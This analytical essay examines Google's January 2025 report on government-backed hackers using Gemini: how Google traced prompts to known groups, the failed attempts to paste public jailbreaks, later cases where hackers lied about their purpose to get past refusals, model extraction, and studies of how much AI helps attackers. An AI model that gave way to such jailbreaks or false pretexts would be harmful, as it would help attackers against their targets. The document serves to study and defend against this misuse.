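# Google's January 2025 report on government-backed hackers' failed attempts to jailbreak Gemini

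## What the report is and how Google could see the hackers' prompts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published on 29 January 2025, examines how government-backed hackers and covert influence operators used Gemini, Google's AI chatbot. The hackers tried a few times to get past Gemini's safeguards with crude methods, and failed. They also used Gemini for research, coding and translation, much as other people do. Google's analysts concluded that this made the hackers faster but gave them no new abilities.

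Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks hackers and influence campaigns. It combines two older teams. Mandiant Intelligence came from Mandiant, a security firm known for investigating break-ins, which Google bought in 2022. The Threat Analysis Group started within Google and defended the company and its users against state-backed attackers. For years the two teams kept separate lists of hacking groups, with different names. GTIG's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) introduced a single system only in July 2026, so the 2025 report uses older labels, such as APT42 for an Iranian group now called CALANQUE ION and APT41 for a Chinese group now called SPIRE CASTLE.

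Google launched the Gemini chatbot in March 2023 as Bard and renamed it in February 2024. Users typed a question or instruction, called a prompt, into a web page or phone app and got back text, code or images. The chatbot ran on a family of large language models, also named Gemini, which software developers could use separately through a programming interface.

### The terms

GTIG uses "advanced persistent threat (APT) actor" to mean a government-backed hacking group that spies or carries out destructive attacks on computer networks. An "information operations (IO) actor" tries to influence online audiences in a deceptive, coordinated way, for instance with networks of fake accounts. The main analysis leaves out ordinary criminals, whom GTIG covers in a short sidebar about scams and about advertisements on underground forums.

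Security analysts call the sequence of stages in an intrusion the attack lifecycle. GTIG used a version with seven stages, starting with reconnaissance, or research on the target. The attacker then prepares malicious code, delivers it, exploits a flaw to run it, installs a foothold and controls that foothold remotely. In the last stage, the attacker achieves their goal, usually theft or damage.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. When Gemini refuses a request as harmful or returns a filtered reply, GTIG calls the result a safety response or a "safety fallback response". Many of the hackers' requests did not trigger one because they were dual-use, meaning they were harmful only because of who asked or why. For example, a network administrator and a spy who has broken into the network may need the same command.

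Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with existing search engines, manuals and public tools. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) distinguished capability uplift, where a model improves people's skills so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster or more numerous. They work at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and drew on GTIG's data. In their terms, GTIG reported some throughput uplift but no novel capability, meaning something an attacker could not do before.

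In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, GTIG's researchers said that the vulnerability research they saw focused on publicly reported flaws. Asking a chatbot to explain such flaws saves a group some reading time, but the group would gain a novel capability only if the chatbot helped it do something new to it, such as find its first zero-day. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

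### From tracked groups to logged prompts

In the foreword, GTIG complained that much of the discussion of AI misuse was "confined to theoretical research". Such studies show that someone could misuse a model, but they don't necessarily reflect what attackers do. Typically, researchers give a model a hacking puzzle and check whether it finds the answer. In tests of this kind by Rodriguez and colleagues, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 puzzles. Such a score helps measure the model's abilities, but it is little evidence of whether an Iranian espionage unit has ever asked the model for help, or with what. GTIG set out to fill that gap with a record of what known attackers had typed.

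GTIG started with attackers it was already following. It used what it calls "a wide variety of technical signals" to track groups and the infrastructure they operate from. It did not list the signals, and had an obvious reason not to, since a group that learns what gives it away will change it. Such signals are typically things like server addresses, domain names and accounts that a group reuses across operations.

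GTIG then compared those signals with activity on Google's own platforms. When a Gemini user matched a known group, GTIG could attribute that user's prompts to the group. Analysts used a language model to help review the prompts and identify what the hackers wanted and whether they were using any new AI-enabled techniques. GTIG did not explain which parts of the review used the model, or how often the analysts or the model made errors.

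Starting from the person who asks catches dual-use requests that scanning all of Gemini's traffic for alarming words could miss. One Chinese group wanted help troubleshooting Impacket, a Python tool for working with network protocols that many people use for legitimate work. GTIG classed the request as malicious because it knew who was asking. A North Korean group asked for information about companies in a range of industries. The request looked innocent, but the group had already tried to attack some of those organisations in campaigns that Google had detected and disrupted. A filter that checked only the wording would probably have let both requests through.

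The report refers to "the period of analysis" without giving dates, but a Google spokesperson told TechTarget that GTIG did the research over the course of 2024. The report covers the Gemini web application and excludes requests sent to the models through the programming interface. This exclusion mattered later, because programs that query a model on their own normally use such an interface. In a November 2025 update, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported malware that queries language models while it runs.

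### What the method could not see

Google has no signals to match for a group it has not identified, so it cannot tell that group's prompts from anyone else's. It also misses a known group that opens a Gemini account sharing nothing with its earlier operations. Both gaps probably bias the sample towards crude attempts, because operators who cover their tracks well are the hardest to link to an account and may also have the patience to work out a better jailbreak. An analyst would therefore expect to find mostly crude attempts in the linked accounts, whether or not more skilful ones took place elsewhere. This bias is inferred from the method, and there is no public figure for estimating its size. When Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the new group names, it cautioned that no two organisations have exactly the same view of the threats.

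Google also has no logs of other companies' chatbots, so it can't read the prompts hackers send them as it can with Gemini. It can sometimes tell that a group has used one. GTIG detected members of APT43, a North Korean group, using several publicly available language-model tools, but said the purpose "is not clear". It guessed from the group's past activity that they might be writing phishing emails and malicious scripts.

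Models that hackers run themselves are even harder to observe. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it outside its developer's monitoring. Hackers can even do this on computers they don't own. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tied a suspected China-linked group to open-weight models running in compromised cloud systems, where the prompts never pass through a commercial provider. Attackers who still use commercial models have also become harder to track. GTIG's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers seeking anonymised access at scale, which makes it harder to match prompts to a known group.

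Even for a correctly linked account, the log ends with Gemini's reply. The analysts could read the code a hacker received, but they could learn whether the hacker ran it, or whether it worked, only if the same material turned up in an attack that Google or Mandiant investigated.

### The low Russian numbers

These gaps matter most for Russia. GTIG found only three Russian government-backed hacking groups on Gemini, and most of what they asked looked benign. It called the reasons unclear and offered three possibilities:

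1. Russian hackers may have avoided Gemini for their own security, staying off Western-controlled platforms so that nobody could monitor them.
2. They may have used AI tools from Russian firms, or run language models on their own machines, which would leave them in full control.
3. They may have preferred other Western models.

All three explanations would produce the same near-empty record, and so would a fourth, that Russian groups used Gemini through accounts Google never linked to them. A little evidence supports the idea of home-grown tools. Russian IO actors asked Gemini about ways to build a chatbot and about software for working with language models, which GTIG thought might point to an interest in AI on infrastructure they control. But those were influence operators, and hacking groups may choose differently. Later evidence supports the use of outside models, since Russian malware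 was found to query another company's model. The low numbers don't show that Russian hackers were uninterested in AI, because none of these explanations requires it.

### The numbers Google left out

GTIG published group counts and percentages without the totals behind them. Iran accounted for three quarters of all prompts from IO actors, for example, but that could mean three hundred prompts or thirty thousand. GTIG did not say how many prompts it reviewed, how many accounts were involved, or how often Gemini refused. It put the attempts with public jailbreak prompts at "a handful of cases". Measuring how well the safeguards worked would require knowing how many harmful requests the hackers made and how many of those Gemini turned down. Without these figures, "unsuccessful" describes only the attempts that GTIG found, and readers cannot calculate a success rate from it.

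The report also doesn't specify which versions of Gemini the hackers used. Google moved the chatbot from Gemini 1.0 to 1.5 during 2024 and added an experimental 2.0 model that December. One model's refusal is weak evidence of how the next would respond, and Google has since reached Gemini 4.

The closest published figure for the size of the January dataset is in a March 2025 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues. They analysed more than 12,000 real-world instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, which GTIG had catalogued across more than 20 countries. They name the January report's Gemini data among their sources, and many of their examples match the report's almost word for word. However, they do not say that 12,000 is the number of prompts behind the January findings. They do not define an instance, which could be one prompt or a whole conversation, and their examples include email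 fraud of the sort that GTIG had put in its sidebar on criminals. The figure suggests that GTIG's wider catalogue ran to thousands of entries, but how many came from Gemini is unknown.

### Google as author and seller

Google sells Gemini, so a finding that its safeguards held is good for sales. The finding also helped Google make its case in Washington. TechTarget reported that on the day of publication, Google's president of global affairs wrote in a separate post that "the defenders are still ahead" for now, and called for government policies that would help American companies keep their lead in AI. Google did not release the logs, so outsiders cannot check how GTIG interpreted them or chose which cases to describe.

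Only Google could have done this study, because outside researchers can test whether a given jailbreak works on Gemini but have no way to learn what a hacking group typed into it. GTIG also disclosed a good deal that does not flatter Gemini, which Google could have left out if it wanted only to reassure its customers. APT42 used Gemini to write and edit material for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access. A North Korean group got short pieces of code from Gemini for checking whether a program was running in the kind of isolated environment that defenders use to study malware.

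Admissions like these deserve more confidence than the report's reassurances, as much because of the method as because of Google's motives. One logged reply is enough to show that Gemini gave a hacker the code he asked for, whether or not the code worked. But the statement that no group made an original or persistent attempt to defeat the safeguards covers only the accounts Google had managed to link to these groups.

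## The attempts to get past Gemini's safeguards and what Gemini returned

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) distinguished two ways attackers can use a language model. They can use it to speed up a campaign, for instance by asking it for phishing text or malware code. They can also instruct a model or an AI agent to take a malicious action, such as finding a user's sensitive data and sending it out. "The overwhelming majority" of what GTIG saw was of the first kind.

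On malicious actions by a model or agent, GTIG referred readers to the list of risks in Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of guidelines for protecting AI systems. One of those risks is prompt injection, where an attacker gets a model to follow instructions that its developer or user never intended. For example, someone might hide a command in an email so that an AI assistant obeys it while summarising the inbox. GTIG treats jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, so it discussed them under AI-focused threats. But the hackers who tried to jailbreak Gemini mostly wanted code to speed up ordinary attacks, and GTIG described no case of a state-backed group hijacking somebody else's AI assistant.

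### Rewording a request and pasting a jailbreak

Some hackers reworded a prompt or sent the same one several times. GTIG called these "more basic measures" and said they failed, but gave no count. Repetition alone is weak evidence that someone is trying to defeat a safeguard, because ordinary users also repeat or reword prompts when they dislike an answer. One North Korean group kept asking for code to record from a webcam after Gemini had supplied several versions, and GTIG guessed that the group was frustrated with the answers.

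Pasting a jailbreak is much better evidence of intent, because the text has no other purpose. In the "handful of cases" that GTIG reported, hackers copied a publicly posted prompt written by somebody else and added a short instruction at the end, such as a basic request for ransomware.

Press coverage often blurred these distinctions. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Nation state backed groups using AI for malicious purposes* (2025) listed jailbreak attempts first, ahead of coding and research, among the ways China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were trying to misuse Gemini. A reader could conclude that jailbreaking was a main activity and that all four countries had tried it, but GTIG did not name the country behind any of the pasted jailbreaks. TechTarget wrote that the hackers "were unsuccessful in finding novel techniques or vulnerabilities", which suggests that they had looked for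 some, whereas GTIG said it saw no original attempts.

### The documented episode

In one attempt GTIG described, an unnamed APT actor copied public jailbreak prompts into Gemini and added basic coding tasks. One task was to encode text from a file and write it to an executable, a file that runs as a program. Gemini returned Python code for converting Base64 to hex. Both are common ways of writing binary data as plain text, and programmers often convert between them.

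The hacker then asked for the same code in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language, and got a safety response. GTIG did not explain why Gemini supplied one version and refused the other. Malware authors have often used VBScript because it runs on many Windows machines without extra software, so one guess is that a filter treated it as a warning sign. Another is that the filter reacted to the conversation as a whole.

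The group also asked Gemini for a Python tool for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many computers. GTIG did not say how Gemini replied to this request. The group later tried again with a different public jailbreak. This time Gemini replied that it could not assist, and the hacker abandoned the session and did not return to the request.

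One of the jailbreak requests produced working code, or at least code that GTIG did not describe as faulty. People often say that the hackers got only safety responses, which is slightly too strong. GTIG came close to saying the same, since it mentioned only "safety fallback responses" and refusals in its general description of the pasted jailbreaks.

Google still had good reason to count the attempt as a failure. A jailbreak succeeds when it gets a model to produce something it would otherwise have refused. Gemini would very probably have converted Base64 to hex for anyone who asked, so the pasted text may have made no difference. The code also seems to have done only part of the task, since GTIG described it as converting between encodings and didn't mention it writing an executable. When the hacker used the second jailbreak to ask for something plainly harmful, Gemini refused.

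GTIG's broader standard was whether Gemini had produced "content that could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign", which leaves a lot to the analysts' judgement. Attackers encode data to hide it, so a conversion script could form a small part of an attack. But they could get the same script from any programming forum, so it would be odd to say that Gemini breached its safeguards by providing one.

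### Requests that failed without a jailbreak

Hackers also asked Gemini for help abusing Google's own products. They wanted advanced phishing techniques for Gmail, code for a Chrome infostealer (a program that collects saved passwords and similar data from the browser), and ways around the checks Google makes when someone opens an account. GTIG called all of these attempts unsuccessful. It said Gemini responded with safety-guided content and generally helpful, neutral advice about coding and security, so some of the hackers did get answers to their requests.

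Several of the requests match entries in GTIG's list of North Korean activity, which includes research into phishing Gmail users, scripts for stealing data from compromised Gmail accounts, and converting part of a Chrome infostealer from one programming language to another. The list records what the groups asked about but not how Gemini replied in each case, so readers can't tell which requests it refused outright and which it answered with harmless generalities.

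GTIG added that it had not seen attackers get better at bypassing Google's defences. Google can judge this better than it could for most other targets, because it runs both Gemini and the products under attack. If a group had asked Gemini about Gmail and then become noticeably better at breaking into Gmail accounts, Google might have seen both.

It is less clear that the safeguards caused two of the failures in the section on China. In one, a group tried to get help reverse engineering Carbon Black, a security product that monitors an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion, and was interested in how its server components handled authentication and health checks. GTIG said the attempt was unsuccessful, but not whether Gemini refused or wasn't capable of the task. In the other, the same group pasted in Python bytecode, the low-level form into which Python programs are translated before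 they run, and asked Gemini to turn it back into readable code. GTIG could not tell what the group was trying to achieve.

In the other case, APT41 asked Gemini about the systems it ran on, including its IP address, its network configuration and the version of its kernel, the core of the operating system. This was the closest thing to reconnaissance against Gemini itself that GTIG described. Gemini replied in a helpful tone with publicly known facts, explained that the details were secret to prevent unauthorised access, and disclosed nothing sensitive. But a language model doesn't normally have access to its server's network settings unless somebody has given it that information or a tool for finding it. GTIG did not say whether Gemini had access to any of the details APT41 wanted. If it did not, APT41's failure is little evidence of how well Gemini protects sensitive information.

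### How much the failures prove

The pasted jailbreaks failed, so Gemini's safeguards stopped some casual attackers. This matters because thousands of people with no skill could copy a public jailbreak that worked. But public jailbreaks are the easiest kind for a developer to prepare for, because the developer can read them too. GTIG printed a picture of one from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GTIG listed adversarial training and checks on a model's inputs and outputs among the standard defences, and a developer can test all of these against known prompts.

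There were also too few attempts to support much confidence. If "a handful" means five independent attempts with the same chance of success, five failures would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 45%. With ten failures, the upper limit would be about 26%. Real attempts aren't independent, and one group made at least two of these, so the true uncertainty is larger.

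More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise only for copied prompts. A determined attacker would write new prompts, study the refusals and keep adjusting, possibly for weeks. GTIG saw nobody do this in its January data, so the failure of the copied prompts doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop such an attacker.

Some ways round a safeguard are harder to spot in the logs than others. An analyst can recognise a pasted jailbreak at once because the text is public, but a hacker who lies about why he wants something may leave a prompt that looks like an ordinary professional question. GTIG's analysts knew which group was asking, which helps, but they still had to notice the lie. They may have missed some, though nothing in the January report indicates that they did.

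### Why the hackers may have tried so little

GTIG did not explain why government-backed groups, some of them very capable, put so little effort into jailbreaking. At least three reasons are plausible, but all are conjecture.

The hackers had little need to get past Gemini's safeguards. Gemini answered many of their everyday questions without a jailbreak, and an experienced hacking group already has tools for the rest of its work. Denial-of-service tools are also available online, so giving up after a refusal, as the group in the documented episode did, is sensible if a few minutes of searching would find one.

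A group that Gemini refused could take its question to another chatbot. GTIG found people on underground forums advertising models with no restrictions, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, and it had seen North Korean hackers use several other companies' AI tools. By 2026, some attackers routinely switched between models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack system connected to several leading commercial models and to models running locally. That doesn't show what hackers were doing in 2024, when fewer good models were available to them.

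Fear of exposure may explain why some groups stayed away from Gemini, but it does not fit many of the groups that used it well. Repeatedly pasting jailbreaks into a Google product is likely to attract Google's attention, and Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) thought Russian groups might have avoided Gemini to escape monitoring. But many of the groups in the report did not behave cautiously and asked Gemini how to attack Google's customers. Later in 2025, an Iranian group gave Gemini a script containing the address of its own control server and an encryption key, and GTIG used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

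The hackers' reasons for giving up affect what we should expect next. If they had little need to jailbreak Gemini, they will probably try harder once models can do something valuable that they can't easily get elsewhere. If they moved to other models, Gemini's logs might continue to show few serious attempts, however useful AI became to them.

### Lying about the purpose

In November 2025, GTIG reported that state-linked hackers had misrepresented their purpose after Gemini refused their requests. It said a China-linked group had used this tactic to get help that Gemini had first withheld. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, and strengthened both the model and its classifiers, the filters that flag harmful requests and replies.

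The China-linked group persisted after a refusal, found a story that worked and used it again, which GTIG had not seen in the January data. This took little technical skill. The problem is hard to fix because the requests were dual-use. A model that always accepts such stories will sometimes help a spy, but always refusing them would turn away real students and security professionals.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) gave a more reassuring account, saying that during 2025 it had seen no direct attacks on the most advanced (frontier) models by the APT or IO actors it tracked. GTIG can't have been counting lies told to a chatbot as direct attacks, because that would contradict its own November report. The statement came in a discussion of model extraction, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. GTIG attributed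 the extraction attempts it saw to private companies and researchers. One campaign involved more than 100,000 prompts. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google was regularly seeing such campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts.

The February report also gives some better evidence for the safeguards than the pasted jailbreaks do. A Chinese group called UNC795 used Gemini several days a week throughout its operations, and Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules. However, GTIG did not say how hard the group tried to get round the refusals.

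In a May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that attackers had not achieved a breakthrough in bypassing the core security logic of frontier models. It also described state-linked groups still lying to Gemini about who they were, which it now called a form of jailbreaking. By that definition, the China-linked group successfully jailbroke Gemini in 2025.

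## What help the hackers did get, and whether it amounts to uplift

Most of the hackers' requests needed no jailbreak. Gemini translated text, explained technical terms and wrote simple code for them, as it would for any user. GTIG saw government-backed hackers use Gemini at every stage of the attack lifecycle.

### How many groups used Gemini

GTIG identified government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries among Gemini's users. It gave group counts for only four of those countries and counted influence operators separately.

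| Country | Hacking (APT) groups | Influence (IO) groups |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | over 10 | 8 |
| China | over 20 | 3 |
| North Korea | 9 | none listed |
| Russia | 3 | 4 |

The Hacker News' *AI for Cyber Operations* (2025) gave a single total of "over 57 distinct threat actors". That figure does not appear in GTIG's text, but it matches the sum of the counts in the table, 42 hacking groups and 15 influence groups, if "over 10" is taken as 10 and "over 20" as 20. SC Media's *Generative AI exploited by dozens of state-backed hackers* cited The Hacker News for more than 57 APT groups across 20 countries, although 15 of the 57 were influence groups and all 57 came from four countries. A longer SC Media article, *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*, came closer to the table's count of 42 hacking groups.

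The true total must be higher than 57. Read literally, "over 10" means at least 11, "over 20" means at least 21, and "more than 20 countries" means at least 17 countries besides these four. Counting just one group for each of those 17 raises the minimum to 61 hacking groups and 76 groups overall.

Even an exact count of the groups would be a poor measure of how heavily they used Gemini, because a group that asked one question counts the same as one that logged in every day. China had roughly twice as many hacking groups on Gemini as Iran, but the Iranian groups used it more in total, so the average Iranian group used it much more than the average Chinese one.

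### What the hacking groups asked for

APT42 accounted for over 30% of Iranian hacking groups' use of Gemini. Its members often pose as journalists or event organisers to win a target's trust, so they need convincing text. They used Gemini to research defence experts and to write and edit phishing material, some of it tailored to a US defence organisation. They also asked for translations into fluent English, which would remove the awkward phrasing that exposes many phishing emails.

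GTIG also said that most of APT42's efforts went into researching publicly known vulnerabilities, for example by asking for a list of critical ones from 2023. This seems to conflict with GTIG's description of the group as focused on phishing, and "most" may refer only to part of the group's activity. Other Iranian groups asked about military technology, including ways to jam satellite signals and F-35 fighter jets. Those questions look more like ordinary intelligence research than preparation for hacking.

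GTIG described Chinese groups as behaving like IT administrators trying to save time. One group asked how to sign a plug-in for Microsoft Outlook and install it silently on every computer in a network. It also asked for a command to find the IP addresses of the network's administrators. A company's IT staff might do both routinely, but an intruder could use them to spread through the network and find its most powerful accounts. Many of the Chinese groups' requests seemed to come from hackers who had already broken in or expected to do so soon.

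North Korean groups used Gemini to apply for jobs. One group drafted cover letters and work proposals, looked up average salaries and asked about jobs on LinkedIn. GTIG linked this to a scheme in which thousands of North Korean IT workers use false identities to get jobs at foreign companies and send their wages to the regime. The scheme has affected hundreds of US companies. Asking a chatbot for a cover letter is usually harmless, but that may have been all the help this group needed from Gemini.

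The few Russian groups asked for little that looked threatening. One wanted help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language, adding encryption to existing code, and understanding how a piece of public malware worked. GTIG described these requests but did not say how Gemini replied.

### What the influence operators asked for

Iranian operators sent three quarters of the information operations prompts. They asked Gemini to make translated text sound like a native English speaker wrote it, to rewrite passages about immigration and crime in a particular tone, and to write headlines that would rank well in search engines. Russian operators rewrote article titles and planned social media campaigns.

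A pro-China network called DRAGONBRIDGE accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese information operations activity. It mostly asked general questions, such as how social media platforms work or what was happening in US and Taiwanese politics. It had Gemini write articles or other content in only a handful of cases.

DRAGONBRIDGE's three quarters is a share of Chinese groups' IO prompts only, so it is much smaller than Iran's three quarters of all IO prompts. Even if Chinese groups had sent the entire remaining quarter, DRAGONBRIDGE's part would have been 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19% of all IO prompts. Russian groups sent some of that quarter, so the true figure is lower, and Iranian operators sent at least four times as many IO prompts as DRAGONBRIDGE.

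GTIG left out the totals, so these shares don't show how much each group used Gemini. Readers also can't use them to compare APT42 with DRAGONBRIDGE, because APT42's is a share of use by Iranian hackers and DRAGONBRIDGE's is a share of use by Chinese influence operations.

### The comparison with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

GTIG concluded that generative AI lets attackers "move faster and at higher volume" without giving them novel capabilities. It compared AI's role for skilled attackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike. Metasploit is an open-source framework for writing attack code and running it against a remote computer. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that security professionals use to simulate attacks on their clients' networks. Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* describes how criminals use unlicensed copies for real attacks.

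GTIG's comparison of AI to these tools is less reassuring than it may sound to readers who don't know them. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), BEACON, the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on a victim's computer, was the malware family its investigators saw most often for five years in a row, before it fell to fourth place in 2025. So in January 2025, GTIG was comparing AI to one of the most widely abused hacking tools. Even a tool that introduces no new kind of attack can do a lot of damage if it saves enough attackers from having to build their own.

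The comparison with Metasploit is also imperfect. Metasploit comes with tested attack code, while a chatbot's code may contain mistakes that the user has to find. But a chatbot can also explain an error message, translate an email and write a cover letter.

GTIG described AI as a learning and productivity tool that helps less skilled attackers develop tools more quickly and adopt existing techniques. This makes it hard to separate gains in speed from gains in capability. If a weak group uses Gemini to learn a technique that stronger groups have used for years, it gains a new ability even though the technique is not new. Rodriguez and colleagues would call this capability uplift. GTIG's statement that it saw no novel capabilities is most convincing about techniques new to the whole field, which its analysts would probably recognise. They would find it much harder to notice one group catching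 up with another.

### Whether Gemini's answers were usable in an attack

GTIG said that nothing Gemini returned was plausibly usable in a successful attack. The claim appears in a passage about attempts to abuse Google's own products, so it may cover only requests such as those about Gmail phishing and stealing data from Chrome. It is believable for those requests, although GTIG did not publish the replies. If it covers everything Gemini gave the hackers, it conflicts with GTIG's own examples.

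Gemini gave a North Korean group code for detecting defenders' test environments by checking for virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. Malware that detects one can stay inactive and appear harmless. Ordinary programs make similar checks, for example to enforce a software licence, and the code was probably too basic to fool a good malware laboratory. But it could plausibly form part of a successful attack.

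Gemini supplied code for recording from a webcam, which spyware could use, but so could video-call software. The hackers kept asking for more versions, so the code may not have worked. If it didn't, the help was less valuable, but an experienced programmer can often fix faulty code faster than write it from scratch.

APT42's phishing material is a stronger counterexample because text needs no debugging, so a hacker can send an email as soon as Gemini has polished it. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) stated that Gemini's safeguards had prevented hackers from using it for phishing and malware development. GTIG's account supports only the narrower claim that Gemini refused the more elaborate or openly malicious requests. It does not show that any particular email or piece of code reached a victim.

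### Why refusals don't limit the help

Much of the work in an intrusion looks like normal programming, system administration or office work, so a safeguard that checks only the wording of requests will let it through. Suppose a group sends 100 requests and Gemini refuses the five that mention malware. Counting the refusals would not measure how much the other 95 answers helped the group.

Stricter refusals could have denied the Chinese group its Outlook instructions, but Gemini would also have had to refuse every administrator who needed them, unless Google knew who was asking. GTIG often did know, because it had matched accounts to groups, and Google used that knowledge to disrupt some of the hackers. Disabling an account cuts off both harmless and harmful answers, but Google has to identify the account's owner first.

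Even when a model refuses, users may eventually get what they want. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that RAND, an American research institute, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals while working on hacking exercises. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. Refusals in that setting partly just delayed users, which a patient state-backed group can tolerate.

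### Why the report measures use and not uplift

To measure uplift, GTIG would have needed to know how well the same attackers would have done without Gemini. It did not follow similar groups without Gemini, or the same groups before they began using it.

GTIG also did not measure outcomes, such as how many hours a group saved, how many more phishing emails it sent, or whether more of its intrusions succeeded. GTIG inferred the "productivity gains" it described from the kinds of requests the hackers made. The inference is reasonable, since people rarely keep using a tool that wastes their time, but users can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

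GTIG came closest to reporting an outcome in its findings on DRAGONBRIDGE, a network that had used a commercial AI service to generate video news presenters as early as 2022. GTIG found that the network's AI-generated videos and images had not won significantly more engagement from real viewers. This evidence is useful, but it concerns other AI tools, not the text that influence operators got from Gemini.

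Much of what Gemini provided was available elsewhere. When North Korean hackers asked about South Korean nuclear power plants, including their locations and security status, Gemini gave public facts that GTIG said were easy to find online. The uplift there is at most the time saved on searching and reading. A fluent translation may save more time for a hacker with poor English, but analysts can't see that difference in a log of prompts.

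Comparing heavy and light users would not show whether Gemini made hackers more effective either. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains, AI use and performance can rise together in an organisation without one causing the other. If Iranian hackers had become more successful in 2024, Gemini might have been the cause, but so might more staff, or more pressure from their government because of the war in Gaza. A group that was already ambitious might both try AI early and break into more networks.

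Without that comparison, GTIG's data don't establish whether Gemini made the hackers much more dangerous or had only a small effect.

### What a controlled study would add

In a controlled study, researchers give people the same hacking tasks, let only some people use AI, and compare the results. Ideally they assign people to the groups at random, so that differences in skill and motivation roughly balance out.

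An early study at Meta did not use random assignment. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) asked 62 employee volunteers, half of them security experts, to spend an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no AI, then an hour on a different challenge with help from Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. With the model, novices completed 22% more stages and took about nine minutes less per stage, while experts completed 6% fewer stages. None of these differences was statistically significant, and practice could explain some of the novices' improvement because everyone used the model second. Novices also said that the work took less mental effort with the model and that they felt they learned faster. Hackers might keep using Gemini for similar reasons, so their continued use doesn't prove that it helps them much.

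Aguirre and colleagues ran a stronger test between September 2025 and January 2026. They randomly gave half of 157 participants access to leading chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other half worked without AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

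A real effect could still produce a result like that. With 40 people in each of two groups, for example, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their completion rates can be as large as 22 percentage points. A trial of that size could easily miss an effect that would matter a great deal across thousands of attackers. The results also become outdated quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents available in April 2026 solved each of the same challenges in under an hour.

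Government hackers differ from volunteers in a trial because they may have years of training, private tools and months to spend on one target. GTIG's logs can help researchers choose realistic tasks, and a trial can then measure how much AI helps with them. The benefit to an attacker also depends on how much of the attack each task takes up. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat 13 major historical attacks without AI. On average, reconnaissance accounted for about 19% of the estimated resources and preparing malicious code about 36%. By those figures, an attacker whose chatbot did all the reconnaissance would still need about 81% of the resources.

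To learn whether a particular group succeeded because of AI, investigators would also have to connect what a hacker received from a model with what later turned up in a victim's network. Aguirre and colleagues recommended that AI companies and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of such links.

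## How outside observers read the report, and how later evidence bears on each reading

Commentators drew different lessons from the January 2025 report. Some thought it confirmed that AI had changed hacking very little, a Google executive argued that it showed defenders were ahead, and others worried that AI had already made hackers faster. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, opened its story with hackers using Gemini to "supercharge" attacks on American targets, but in the same story put an expert's comments under the heading "Game unchanged".

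### "Not a game changer"

Adam Segal directs the cyberspace policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He told VOA that AI had sped up some tasks, such as writing phishing emails and finding code, but had not dramatically changed hacking. Sergey Shykevich, who manages a threat intelligence group at the security firm Check Point, told TechTarget that his company's findings closely matched Google's. He said hackers mostly used AI to streamline their daily work, and "we still don't see creation of sophisticated or previously unseen malware".

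OpenAI and Microsoft had reached much the same conclusion in February 2024, after a joint investigation. OpenAI closed the accounts of five groups linked to the governments of Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the groups had used its models to research public information, translate, look for errors in code and do basic programming. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". Virtualization Review (2024) quoted Microsoft as saying that neither company had yet seen "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques resulting from hackers' use of AI.

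These four accounts agree, but they are not all independent. OpenAI and Microsoft worked together, and Fortune (2024) noted that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all sell AI models, so they benefit if people believe that hackers gain little from using such models. Check Point sells protection against hackers and has, if anything, the opposite incentive, so Shykevich's agreement is stronger evidence.

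Because Segal said "so far" and Shykevich said "at present", later events can show how long their description stayed accurate, but not that it was wrong about 2024.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity and had begun deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". It listed five examples.

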